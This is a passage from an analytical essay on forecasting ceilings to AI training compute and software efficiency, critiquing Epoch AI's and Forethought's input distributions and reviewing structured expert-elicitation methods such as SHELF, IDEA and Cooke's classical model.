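where t is the delay per layer for each batch, L the number of layers, D the number of training tokens and B the number of tokens in a batch. If developers will not train for longer than nine months, this formula limits the data and so the compute. With batches of 60 million tokens and a delay of 120 microseconds, the limit is about 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Slower links between servers could raise the delay to 400 microseconds and lower the limit to 7 × 10^30.

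For electricity, the paper starts from estimates that American data centres draw a little over 20 gigawatts on average. The utility Dominion had said that its data-centre customers use 60% of their rated capacity, and experts consulted for the paper suggested 40 to 50%. Dividing 20 by 0.6 and by 0.4 gives a capacity of 33 to 50 gigawatts, and the paper uses 40 as its central figure. Based on forecasts from utilities and analysts, it projects growth of 10 to 30% a year. Its central rate of 15% would bring capacity to about 90 gigawatts by 2030. It sets aside 60 gigawatts of that for ordinary computing, leaving 30 for AI. Its guess is that the best-supplied company would hold a third of this and put 80% of its share into one training run, which gives about 8 gigawatts.

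The growth rates have a large effect, because they compound over six years and because AI gets only the capacity that other uses leave. At 10% a year, total capacity in 2030 would be 71 gigawatts and AI would get 11. At 30%, the total would be 193 gigawatts and AI would get 133, twelve times as much. The forecast also uses a range of 30 to 100% a year for growth in chip production, based on manufacturers' plans for advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. After six years, production would be 13 times as high at the top of that range as at the bottom.

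Only a few of the numbers, including the figure for rated capacity, came from conversations with experts. One expert also said that the United States had little spare power. Others expected commercial optical fibres to carry up to 3 terabits a second, although laboratories had demonstrated 700. The authors judged that the experts' figure roughly agreed with their own extrapolation of about 5 terabits a second. The article reports these opinions as single figures or ranges, without probabilities.

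Elsewhere, the authors had to choose between published results. To count images as training data, they needed to know how many text tokens an image is worth, and the studies they found implied anything from about 2 to 1,024. They chose a range of 2 to 290 because most of the evidence pointed to the lower figures, and called the range an "extremely rough guess".

### From three guesses to a simulation

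For each input, the authors wrote down a 10%, a 50% and a 90% quantile. They say that these rest on the evidence they could find and on their "own guesses and intuitions". They then fitted a metalog distribution, a flexible type of curve that an analyst can pass through a few chosen quantiles. In its basic form with three terms, the value at probability p is

Q(p) = a + b ln(p / (1 − p)) + c (p − 0.5) ln(p / (1 − p))

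Three guesses give three equations, which determine a, b and c exactly. The parameter a is the median, b depends on the distance between the 10% and 90% quantiles, and c makes the curve lopsided if the median is not halfway between them. Epoch AI also kept percentages between 0 and 100 and prevented growth rates from turning negative. Below the 10% quantile and above the 90% quantile, the formula rather than any belief about extreme values determines the curve's shape.

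The inputs may also depend on each other. If investors spend heavily on chips, they will probably pay for power stations too. The authors represented these links with rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how far two quantities tend to be high or low together. They chose the correlations by judgement as well.

| Inputs | Correlation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of data-centre power and growth of chip production | 0.5 | Large investments in one go with investments in the other |
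| Growth of data-centre power and size of the largest campus | 0.5 | Very large sites suggest faster growth overall |
| Growth of data-centre power and bandwidth between data centres | 0.3 | A large effort on power probably includes bandwidth |
| Length of a run and growth of data-centre power | 0.5 | Developers train for longer if power is scarce |
| Length of a run and growth of chip production | 0.5 | Developers train for longer if chips are scarce |
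| Length of a run and growth of chip efficiency | −0.7 | Slow progress in chips makes long runs worthwhile |
| Stocks of text, images and video, each pair | 0.7 | Where one kind of data is plentiful, the others probably are too |

A Gaussian copula adds the correlations to the simulation. For each input, the computer draws a number from a set of bell curves with the required correlations, converts it to a percentile, and looks up that percentile on the input's metalog curve. If power growth lands on its 90th percentile, chip production will tend to be high as well, but each input keeps its own metalog distribution. Repeating the draw many times gives a distribution for the largest possible run.

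Two of the correlations seem to have the wrong sign. If developers train for longer when power is scarce, then the length of training runs should correlate negatively with growth in power. The same applies to chip production.

The sign of the correlation matters because compute is the product of power, efficiency and time. A positive correlation makes high power coincide with long runs, which widens the range of compute, while a negative one narrows it. For a rough upper bound on the effect, suppose that the correlation applies to power itself and that the logarithms of power and run length follow bell curves. The article's 80% intervals are 2 to 45 gigawatts for power and 2 to 9 months for run length. The 80% interval for their product then spans a factor of about 60 if the correlation is 0.5, and about 15 if it is −0.5.

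The article gives these 80% intervals for the largest run that each limit would allow in 2030:

| Limit | 80% interval in FLOP | High end divided by low end |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 100 |
| Chips | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 50 |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 3,300 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 | 33 |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible by the end of the decade. It thought electricity would probably be the first limit reached, followed by chips. Fourfold annual growth would lead to the same figure, so Epoch AI expected that the trend could continue.

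The article calls runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP "likely" feasible, and in one place "very likely", but its interval for electricity supports less confidence. That figure is the exact midpoint of the interval on a logarithmic scale, so electricity alone would allow a run of that size with a probability of roughly one half. The other limits can only reduce this probability.

This is probably because the authors made their estimates cautious on purpose. They assumed that power supply would not grow beyond what utilities and analysts forecast, although they thought a developer willing to pay for new power stations could get much more within three to five years. They also left out synthetic data. A deliberately cautious range isn't an 80% interval in the ordinary sense, so a modeller who reuses it as a prior has to guess how far to adjust for the caution.

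### A ceiling on software efficiency

Forecasters have much less information for estimating how far software can improve, since no utility or chip manufacturer publishes plans for it. Davidson and Houlden need such an estimate in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which models a scenario in which AI can do all the work of AI research. Better AI software then means more and better researchers, who improve the software further. To isolate this feedback loop, Davidson and Houlden hold the amount of computing hardware constant and estimate how fast software would improve and when it would stop improving.

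The central quantity is r, the number of times that software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the simplest version of the model, software would then become infinitely good in a finite time, so the authors add a ceiling. If the ceiling is N doublings away at the start, the value of r after n doublings is

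r = r₀ (1 − n/N)

Returns (r) therefore fall by the same amount with each doubling and reach zero at the ceiling. Each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, where p measures how much it helps to have more researchers working at once and has a median value of 0.3.

The ceiling affects progress long before software gets near it. With the paper's median starting value of r₀ = 1.2, r falls to 1 after a sixth of the distance, measured in doublings, and progress then starts to slow. If the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, this happens after fewer than two orders of magnitude. Halfway to the ceiling, r is 0.6 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. If growth instead followed a logistic curve towards a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, it would be only 0.0003% slower at that halfway point than with no ceiling.

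So the result depends on where the limit is and on the assumed path to it. Forethought acknowledges that its assumption about the path could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse far from the limit, for example because large improvements need experiments that the available hardware cannot run, or they might stay near their present value until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

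### Seven factors and a uniform distribution

To estimate the distance to the ceiling, the paper uses human learning as a halfway mark. It estimates that a human brain performs 10^24 FLOP while learning over a lifetime, and assumes that training the first AI able to automate AI research will take 10^28 FLOP. On these figures, that AI would learn 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. Because both figures are very uncertain, the paper widens the gap from four orders of magnitude to a range of two to six.

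They then ask how far human learning falls short of the best possible learning, and list seven possible improvements:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Far more training data for a system as large as the brain | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 |
| A larger share of the data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better data, such as expert teaching material | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 |
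| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2 |
| Combining the traits that make some people more able than others | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination, with copies sharing their internal states | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Total | | 4 to 14 |

The largest entry is based on a calculation about the brain, which has perhaps 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, assuming one per second. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter for language models, that is far too little data for its size. The calculation found that an equally good model could use 4.5 orders of magnitude less compute. The paper uses a range of one to five orders of magnitude because the rule may not apply to brains. Several of the other entries are closer to pure guesses, and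 the paper says it is hard to know how big the gain from algorithms will be.

The authors thought an upper end of 14 orders of magnitude was "extremely high" and suspected that some of the improvements overlapped, so they cut it to 10. Adding the gap of two to six gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They gave this range a uniform distribution, in which a limit between 6 and 7 orders of magnitude away is as likely as one between 15 and 16, and a limit beyond 16 is impossible. Because training compute multiplied by software efficiency had recently grown about tenfold a year, they also described the range as 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates.

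With this ceiling and distributions for the other inputs, the simulation gives a 57% chance that at least three years' worth of AI progress happens within one year, and an 18% chance that ten years' worth does.

The ceiling also affects the paper's estimate of the starting value r₀. The paper first puts r₀ at 1.7, then lowers it to 1.2 to account for the three orders of magnitude of software progress it assumes by 2030. It assumes that r falls by 0.17 per order of magnitude because the limit is about ten orders of magnitude away. If the limit were six away, the same adjustment would give 0.85, and progress would slow down from the start. If it were 16 away, r₀ would be about 1.4. A more distant ceiling should therefore go with a higher r₀, but the paper gives each its own distribution and describes no link between them. Linking them would make both very large and very small jumps in progress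 more likely.

### The objection that nothing limits the ranges

In the online discussion of the paper, one reader asked why better learning algorithms should bring a gain of 3 to 30 times and not 300, or 3 million. The reader also asked what rules out a 3,000-fold gain from better data if a 300-fold gain is possible. Known physical limits hardly restrict these numbers, and the reader found no argument in the paper that did. The reader also worried that the equations and simulations would make people think the forecast had more evidence behind it than it did.

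Davidson replied that he had interviewed various people about how learning could become more efficient than in the brain and how large they guessed the gains would be. He had then asked others to review the results. He agreed that the entry for better algorithms was "especially ungrounded", since it covered every improvement the list had missed. He also accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in the simulation, and thought a week of research and expert interviews could improve the estimate substantially.

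Davidson did not accept that the paper had no evidence about the limit. He argued that ten orders of magnitude is a very large gain for machine learning, where the biggest improvement in training efficiency he could cite was about two orders of magnitude in three years. Another reader objected that this historical figure measures how much less compute is needed to reach a fixed level of ability, while the ceiling concerns how much more ability one can get from fixed compute, and there may be more room for that. The reader also noted that the cost of transistors fell by roughly eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson conceded the point about the historical figure.

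The objection is strongest against the upper end of the range. The interviews are some evidence that large gains are possible, because people with relevant knowledge could name several. But thinking of a 30-fold gain doesn't show that a 300-fold gain is impossible, and the paper treats the largest gain people suggested as the largest possible. The cut from 14 to 10 orders of magnitude made this worse by lowering the top of the range because it seemed too high.

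### Reworking the example

Adding up all the low figures and all the high figures also treats the seven factors as if they moved together, so that if one gain is at the bottom of its range, all of them are. If they vary independently, some will usually turn out high and others low, so the total will rarely be near either extreme.

The size of this effect is easy to work out under simple assumptions. Suppose that each range is an 80% interval, that the logarithm of each gain follows a bell curve, and that the gains are independent. The midpoints of the seven ranges add up to 8.9 orders of magnitude. The widths combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

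√(4² + 0.52² + 2² + 1.52² + 0.52² + 1² + 0.52²) ≈ 4.9

Simply adding the widths would give 10.1 orders of magnitude, or an interval of about 4 to 14. The 80% interval for the seven factors is instead about 6.5 to 11.4. Including the gap between the AI and human learning in the same way gives a total of 9.7 to 16.1, centred on 12.9.

Forethought estimates that software would have to improve by roughly 10 orders of magnitude to fit ten years of progress into one. The table shows how the probability that the ceiling is higher than that depends on the method.

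| Treatment of the ranges | Interval for the total, in orders of magnitude | Chance that the limit exceeds 10 | Chance that it exceeds 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform distribution after the cut, as in the paper | 6 to 16 (full range) | 60% | 0% |
| No cut, all factors move together | 5.9 to 20 (80% interval) | 70% | 29% |
| No cut, all factors independent | 9.7 to 16.1 (80% interval) | 88% | 11% |

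Undoing the cut raises the chance of exceeding 10 from 60% to 70%, and treating the factors as independent raises it to 88%. These figures are illustrative, and 88% is probably too high. The paper's concern about overlap is justified, because if two items on the list partly describe the same improvement, the total counts it twice. An overlap worth two orders of magnitude would lower the 88% to about 64%, close to the paper's own figure. The factors are also unlikely to be fully independent, since anyone who thinks evolution made the brain nearly optimal should lower several of them at once.

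The calculation also shows that the reader's objection matters mainly at the far end of the range. Raising the upper figure for better algorithms from 30 to 3 million, and keeping everything else independent, moves the chance of a limit beyond 10 orders of magnitude from 88% to 94%, and the chance of a limit beyond 16 from 11% to 43%. A forecast that depends on the far end is therefore very sensitive to a number that Davidson himself called ungrounded.

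If the factors are independent, the ranges for the gain from giving a brain-sized system more data and the gap between the AI and human learning account for four fifths of the variance in the total. Experts could narrow the total much more by refining these two ranges than by refining the three factors that run only from 3 to 10. They would also need to say how far the factors overlap, which the interviews may not have covered.

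### Ceilings in two other models

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, an influential forecast of when AI would transform the economy, devotes most of its detail to estimating how much compute it would take to train such an AI with 2020 algorithms. Cotra based the estimate on six comparisons with biology, and the combined distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. When developers can afford that much compute depends on three trends, which Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* lists as better algorithms, cheaper computation and greater willingness to spend.

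Ceilings apply to those three trends because each could stop growing before developers reach the required compute. The comment on the draft describes Cotra's figures for them as guesses. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review, says the report's premises were impressively correct but its forecast date was twenty years too late. It looks for the error in the steps between the two.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, includes ceilings explicitly. It multiplies the growth rate of software efficiency S by

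(log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S₀)

where S₀ is the efficiency at the start and S_max the highest achievable level. The factor is 1 at the start and falls to zero at the ceiling, and hardware efficiency follows the same rule. As in Davidson and Houlden's model, the slowdown begins at once. If the ceiling is 10,000 times the starting level, growth is already a quarter slower after the first tenfold improvement.

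*GATE* has preset values for the two maxima but lets users replace them. This avoids presenting one guess as the answer, although a user who knows nothing about the limits of software still has to enter a value.

*GATE* caps the total amount of computing hardware at a fixed physical limit of 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year. It calculates this limit by multiplying 1% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth in a year by the best efficiency that present chip technology could theoretically achieve, on the grounds that computers beyond that point would produce too much heat. If Q is the installed capacity and C the limit, the usable capacity is Q / (1 + Q/C). This formula has almost no effect until Q comes close to C. It removes about 1% of capacity when Q is 1% of C, and half when Q equals C. A forecast for the next decade could therefore leave this limit out, although another ceiling in the model slows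 growth from the first year.

### Advantages of choosing distributions by judgement

The main advantage of this approach is speed. A few people can cover dozens of inputs in one project, including quantities that no institution measures. Without the guesses, the simulation could not run, and readers would have to work out for themselves what a limit of 6 or 16 orders of magnitude implies.

It can also be very transparent. Epoch AI published its code, a list of its inputs with their sources, and a reason for each correlation, so an outsider can see that two of the correlations have signs that do not match the reasons given. Forethought offers an online version of its model in which anyone can enter other values.

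These estimates are also easy to revise. An early version of Davidson and Houlden's paper gave the sum of the seven upper figures as 12. After a reader added them up and got 14, Davidson corrected the sum but still cut it to 10. He also reran the model with 16 in place of 10. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one hardly changed, but the chance of fitting ten years into one rose by about ten percentage points. Readers could therefore see, within a single discussion, which conclusion depended on the disputed number.

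They could check the addition but not the seven ranges. The paper does not report who suggested each figure, what question they were answering, or how likely they thought the true gain was to fall outside the range.

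## How to ask an expert for a distribution over a limit

Risk analysts avoid gaps like those in Forethought's record by using an elicitation, a set procedure in which an expert expresses uncertainty about a quantity as probabilities. They settle the wording first, take every expert through the same steps and record the answers.

### Wording the question

"When will data run out?" could mean several things. One expert may think of web pages and another of all text, images and video. "Run out" might mean that a developer has used every page once, or that more passes over the same pages no longer help. Each expert will also assume some budget and level of technology. If their answers differ, the forecaster can't tell whether the experts disagree about the world or understood the question differently.

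Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, advise stating the time, the place, the unit, the method of measurement and the precision required. A good test is whether two people who later had all the evidence would have to give the same answer. A better question about data might be:

> A developer with unlimited money, chips and electricity starts a training run on 1 January 2030, using the best methods published by then. It may train on any public text written by people, as many times as it likes, but not on text from AI models. How many FLOP can the run use before a further tenfold increase would improve the model's prediction of new text by less than half as much as it would with unlimited fresh text?

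The threshold of one half is arbitrary, but a soft limit needs some threshold. Assuming unlimited money, chips and electricity keeps other limits out of the expert's answer. Otherwise, an expert might allow for a limited budget without saying so, and a model with its own spending limit would then count the budget twice.

Experts also answer better in units they work with. A specialist in web text could estimate the stock of text in tokens and leave the conversion to FLOP to the forecaster. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes a 2014 workshop on how many long-term illnesses people aged 85 and over in the UK would have in 2035. The experts estimated only the percentage change in the rate per thousand people. The organisers multiplied that change by the 2012 rate and the projected population, which they took from existing data. A forecaster could split an electricity-based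 limit on compute in the same way, asking a grid planner for gigawatts and a chip designer for FLOP per joule.

### Asking whether the limit will bind

Asking for quantiles assumes that a ceiling exists. An expert might think there is a 40% chance that synthetic text will make the supply of human text irrelevant. That expert cannot honestly give a 90% quantile, because any number, however large, has at least a 40% chance of being too low. The expert may then name an absurdly large number, or answer as if the ceiling were certain to bind.

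It is better to ask first for the probability that a shortage of human text will hold back training compute before some date, such as 2040, and then for quantiles of the compute level at which this would happen if it does. Suppose the expert gives a 60% chance of such a shortage and, if it happens, a median of 10^29 FLOP and a 90% quantile of 10^31. The overall chance that the shortage stops growth below 10^29 FLOP is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, and the chance that it does so below 10^31 is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. Taking the quantiles at face value would give 50% and 90%. Different people can also answer the two questions, which is useful because someone who knows how much text exists may know little about synthetic data.

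Hemming, Hanea and colleagues met a similar problem with zero in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*. Some of the experts they asked about the Great Barrier Reef gave zero as both their lowest value and their best guess. No continuous distribution can have a 5% quantile equal to its median, so the analysts replaced the zeros with tiny numbers such as 0.00001 and 0.0001. This did little harm because the replacements were close to zero. The same fix fails for an expert who thinks there may be no ceiling, because that expert puts some probability on infinity and no finite number is close to it.

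O'Hagan's Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) is a package of documents and software for running elicitations. Version 4 has a template for eliciting one quantity given the value of another. O'Hagan warns that experts find conditional judgements harder and that almost no research shows which ones they make reliably. Judgements that depend on a yes-or-no condition are probably among the easier ones.

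### Cooke's method, SHELF, IDEA and Delphi

In Roger Cooke's classical model, experts give their estimates separately, usually in person to a facilitator. Each expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile for every quantity. They also answer ten to fifteen seed questions whose answers the analyst knows, and their scores on these can determine their weights in the combined distribution. Keeping the experts apart prevents a dominant personality from swaying the others, but it also prevents them from hearing arguments that might change their minds.

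SHELF brings about four to eight experts together to agree on one distribution:

1. The organisers collect the evidence in a dossier, train the experts in judging probabilities and take them through a practice question. The experts agree on the exact definition of the quantity.
2. Each expert privately writes down a lowest and a highest plausible value. The facilitator asks them to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside this range. Anyone who would find the report believable should widen the range.
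3. Each expert gives a median and then two quartiles, which together divide the possible values into four equally likely parts.
4. The facilitator reveals the answers, and the experts explain their differences with reference to the dossier.
5. The group agrees on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the discussion. The facilitator picks three values and asks what probability this observer would give to the quantity lying above or below each.
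6. The facilitator fits a curve, tells the group what it implies and changes it if they object.

The imaginary observer lets experts who still disagree settle on a distribution. O'Hagan says they have never failed to do so in his experience, but they can end up too confident. In the 2014 workshop, the five experts agreed on a 20% chance that the rate of illness would rise by more than 4%, although only one of them had privately put the chance below 25%. O'Hagan says they had reasons for this, but the written record omits them, so a reader can't judge them. He also says the method needs an experienced facilitator. According to the official SHELF website, however, an untrained person who follows the documents carefully should be able to run a competent elicitation.

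The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines private answers with discussion. Experts answer alone, see each other's answers, discuss them, and then revise their own in private. They use the discussion to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, and need not agree. The analyst then combines the revised answers, usually with equal weights. For each quantity, experts answer four questions in a fixed order:

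1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

For the probability of an event, such as a ceiling binding, experts give only a lowest, a highest and a best estimate.

Delphi, an older method, also uses repeated private estimates. The experts stay anonymous and receive a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. The European Food Safety Authority has a version for probability distributions, but its first attempt to use it failed. The organisers had emailed detailed instructions, but the answers showed that the experts had either not read or not understood them.

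IDEA can also be run by email, which suits a panel spread across companies and countries. Hemming and colleagues allow two weeks to four months for preparation and two to six weeks for the elicitation. They recommend no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work, so a forecaster with dozens of uncertain inputs has to choose which ones to ask the panel about.

The protocols differ on when experts should see the evidence. SHELF provides a dossier at the start, because people otherwise rely on whatever comes to mind most easily. Hemming and colleagues withhold background data until the discussion, so that experts don't simply adjust a number from the briefing. Withholding the data until then seems better for AI ceilings, because a dossier would give every panellist the same few figures, many of them from Epoch AI. But many panellists will already know these figures, so withholding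 the dossier only partly helps.

O'Hagan says nobody can tell which protocol is most accurate. A proper test would randomly assign many real experts to different protocols and have them answer questions in their own field, which researchers have considered impractical.

### Overconfidence and the form of the question

Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, whatever the protocol. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, for 90% intervals on 40 quantities. Half were about the technology industry and half about the university, so each group was expert on one half. Overall, about 40% of the intervals contained the true value.

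Expertise made little difference to how often the intervals contained the truth. On questions with a percentage as the answer, experts' intervals contained it 44% of the time and novices' 41%. The experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, and these two effects nearly cancelled. On quantities with no upper bound, experts did slightly better than novices, at 43% against 36%. McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the results for the percentage questions, and the students expected the experts' intervals to contain the truth about 75% of the time.

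The students did especially badly on unbounded questions about the industry, where the true values averaged 27 billion. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that novices have trouble making intervals wide enough when the numbers are so large. Training compute can exceed 10^26 FLOP, so asking experts to answer in orders of magnitude may help, although the experiment did not test this.

These hit rates may make experts look worse than they are. O'Hagan points out that researchers may unconsciously choose quantities with surprising values, which even sensible intervals will often miss. Experts who fear the consequences of being wrong may give ranges that are too wide.

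It also helps to ask for the low and high ends of a range separately, perhaps because this makes people search their memory twice. Soll and Klayman found this improvement in 2004, but Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, describe it as slight. In an experiment cited in a post that Mandelkern co-wrote, people gave 80% intervals as a single range, and only 39% of these contained the truth. Soll and Klayman also found that some intervals were only 40% as wide as they should have been. If this carried over to orders of magnitude, an expert whose range spanned four orders of magnitude should have given one that spanned ten.

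The four-step question comes from *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010). In the usual three-point format, experts are given a confidence level and provide limits and a best guess to match it. In the four-step format, they choose the limits and then say how confident they are in them. Speirs-Bridge's team tested the formats in three studies, two with public health experts (21 and 24 people) and one with 34 ecologists and biologists. Across the studies, 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time, much better than in most earlier research. The four-step format beat the three-point one by 0.61 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true advantage could be large or close to zero.

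Another approach is to divide the whole range into bins and ask for the probability of each. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) found in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* that this gave better intervals than asking for a 90% interval directly. Hu and Simmons suspected that people put some probability in every bin merely because the bin is on the form. They ran ten preregistered studies in which everyone reported their confidence in the same way, whether or not they had filled in the bins. In one study, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Some then gave probabilities for eight ranges of scores, some gave a 90% interval, and some did neither. All then said how likely their prediction was to be within five points of the result.

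Across the ten studies, filling in the bins usually raised confidence and sometimes had no effect, contrary to what Hu and Simmons had expected. The participants predicted sports results and other people's preferences, so technical experts may behave differently. Still, a wide distribution from a form with bins may not mean the expert is unsure.

The choice of bins also affects the answers. O'Hagan asked people on a training course how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. People given a single bin for "less than 60" assigned it an average probability of 7.7%, while those given two bins for the same outcomes assigned them 10.4% in total. The sample was small, but the result fits earlier research. A forecaster who gives an expert one bin for everything above 10^32 FLOP may therefore get a thinner upper tail than one who gives three.

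Numbers in a question can pull answers towards them, an effect called anchoring. O'Hagan asked participants in ten courses for the probabilities that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million and more than 2 million Muslims in England and Wales. About 90 people answered in each order. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities on average for both, and this held in every course except for one reversal in one course. An interviewer who begins with "could a training run ever exceed 10^33 FLOP?" may therefore raise all the answers that follow. SHELF and IDEA avoid this by having the experts supply the first numbers.

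*More-Or-Less Elicitation* has people make a series of choices in a computer program, which calculates a range consistent with those choices. In four experiments, this greatly reduced overconfidence compared with eight methods that required direct estimates.

A forecaster could instead stretch every expert's interval by a fixed factor. The psychologist Jon Baron, quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), doubts that any mathematical correction will work consistently but thinks some psychological methods might help a lot.

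Extreme quantiles seem the hardest to judge. O'Hagan asked course participants how long a taxi ride to Heathrow might take. Their first answer averaged about 90 minutes, whether he asked for a time they were 95% sure the journey would not exceed or one they were "almost sure" it would not. He therefore thinks it unwise to rely on 5% and 95% quantiles, as Cooke's method does, and prefers quartiles. Work by Budescu and Du in 2007 also suggests caution about extreme quantiles, since people's 90% intervals were too narrow, while their 70% intervals were about right and their 50% intervals were too wide. But quartiles don't show how the outer half of the distribution is spread, so the analyst needs another source for the tails.

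### What the fitted curve adds

Suppose an expert gives 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of 10^28, 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP for a ceiling. Many distributions fit these three quantiles. Each distribution in the table is over the exponent.

| Curve through the same three quantiles | Chance of more than 10^33 FLOP | Chance of more than 10^34 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0% | 0% |
| Normal | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Three-term metalog, the type Epoch AI used | 3.6% | 1.2% |
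| Student t with 3 degrees of freedom | 4.6% | 2.3% |

The uniform curve ends at 10^32.5, so it makes 10^33 impossible. To match the quantiles, the normal curve needs a standard deviation of 2/1.28, or 1.56 orders of magnitude, which puts 10^33 at 1.92 standard deviations above the median. The Student t resembles the normal but has heavier tails. If a milestone needs 10^34 FLOP, the probability that the ceiling allows it is more than four times as high under the t as under the normal, and nothing the expert has said favours either curve.

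Choosing the curve that fits best doesn't solve this. A guide to the SHELF software fits ten standard curves to quartiles of 25%, 30% and 40% for a candidate's share of the vote. The fitted chance of a share below 40% is between 76.7% and 77.5% for all ten, but their 95% quantiles range from 48.6% to 64.1%, and a simple histogram has a 95% quantile of 88%. The best-fitting curve has the highest 95% quantile of the ten, although the quartiles contain no information about the tail.

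Analysts need a further assumption to fit a distribution to an expert's answers to IDEA's four-step questions. Suppose an expert gives 10^28 and 10^32 as the lowest and highest values, 10^30 as the best guess, and 60% as the confidence. Analysts often convert this to a 90% interval by stretching both sides by 90/60 on a log scale, which gives 10^27 to 10^33. If the exponent is normally distributed, the correct factor is 1.95, which gives 10^26.1 to 10^33.9. Hemming and colleagues say that the basic protocol was not designed to produce a distribution, and that analysts should tell experts about such assumptions before and during the elicitation.

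Cooke's method uses no standard curve. As Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, explains, the analyst spreads the probability evenly between each pair of neighbouring quantiles. For quantities that people think of in orders of magnitude, Cooke advises spreading it evenly over the logarithm. The outermost pieces also need end points, so the analyst takes the lowest value L and the highest value U among all the experts' quantiles, and the true answer if it is known, and extends the range by k per cent on each side:

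L* = L − k(U − L)/100 and U* = U + k(U − L)/100

The analyst chooses k, and 10 is common. If the expert above is the only one asked, the exponents run from 28 to 32, so k = 10 extends the range to 27.6 and 32.4. The top 10% of the probability then lies between 10^32 and 10^32.4, and a ceiling above 10^33 has zero probability. The distribution also has an odd shape, because the probability per order of magnitude is higher just above the 90% quantile than just below it.

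The range also depends on the other experts' answers. If a second panellist gives a 90% quantile of 10^35, and nobody goes below 10^28, the upper end moves to 10^35.7. The first expert's top 10% now stretches from 10^32 to 10^35.7, so the chance of more than 10^33 rises from zero to 7.3%, even though that expert's answers haven't changed. Cooke describes the tails in expert judgement as "poorly constrained" and uses a measure of information that is insensitive to them. This is reasonable for scoring experts, but the rule is not enough for a forecast that depends on extreme ceilings.

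The best remedy is to show the expert the curve's tails before using it. In the 2014 workshop, the experts rejected a Student t because it was symmetric and their beliefs were lopsided. They then chose a shifted lognormal, and the facilitator pointed out that it ruled out a fall of more than 2%. The experts accepted the curve because they thought such a fall was unlikely enough to ignore.

For a ceiling on compute, the facilitator could say that the curve gives a 5% chance of more than 10^33 FLOP and ask whether that seems too high or too low. But the taxi example suggests that people can't easily tell a 5% chance from a 1% chance, so it helps to explain what a run that large would require. At the efficiency estimated earlier for Grok 3's hardware, a run of 10^33 FLOP over 100 days would need about 390 terawatts. Chips 50 times as efficient would still need about 8 terawatts, about 2,000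 times the power EPRI projects for the largest run of 2030. An engineer can judge whether that much power is conceivable by the date in the question. If the expert still can't choose between two curves, the forecaster can run the model with each and report both results.

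## How experts are scored and weighted by their answers to known questions

Experts asked about the same ceiling will usually give different distributions, but a forecasting model needs a single one. The simplest solution is to average them with equal weights. Cooke's classical model instead weights the experts by how well their distributions fit the true answers to seed questions from their own field.

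### Statistical accuracy

For each seed question, an expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true answers should fall into these intervals in the proportions

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

The analyst counts how many of the N true answers fell into each interval and divides by N to get the observed shares, s. The gap between observed and expected shares is

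I(s, p) = Σ s ln(s/p)

The sum runs over the four intervals, and an empty interval adds nothing. I is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge.

Even an expert with perfect probabilities will show some gap by chance. For such an expert, if N is large and the questions are independent, 2N·I follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a standard curve for the size of chance deviations. It has 3 degrees of freedom and not 4 because the shares must add up to 1. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a chi-square variable exceeds the value the expert got:

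accuracy = P(χ²₃ > 2N·I(s, p))

An expert's calibration score is a p-value, the chance that an expert with perfect probabilities would do at least as badly through bad luck. It measures how well the data support the expert's probabilities. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, stresses that the analyst isn't testing experts in order to reject them.

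Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. For expert A, the numbers of true answers in the four intervals are 1, 4, 4 and 1. Then

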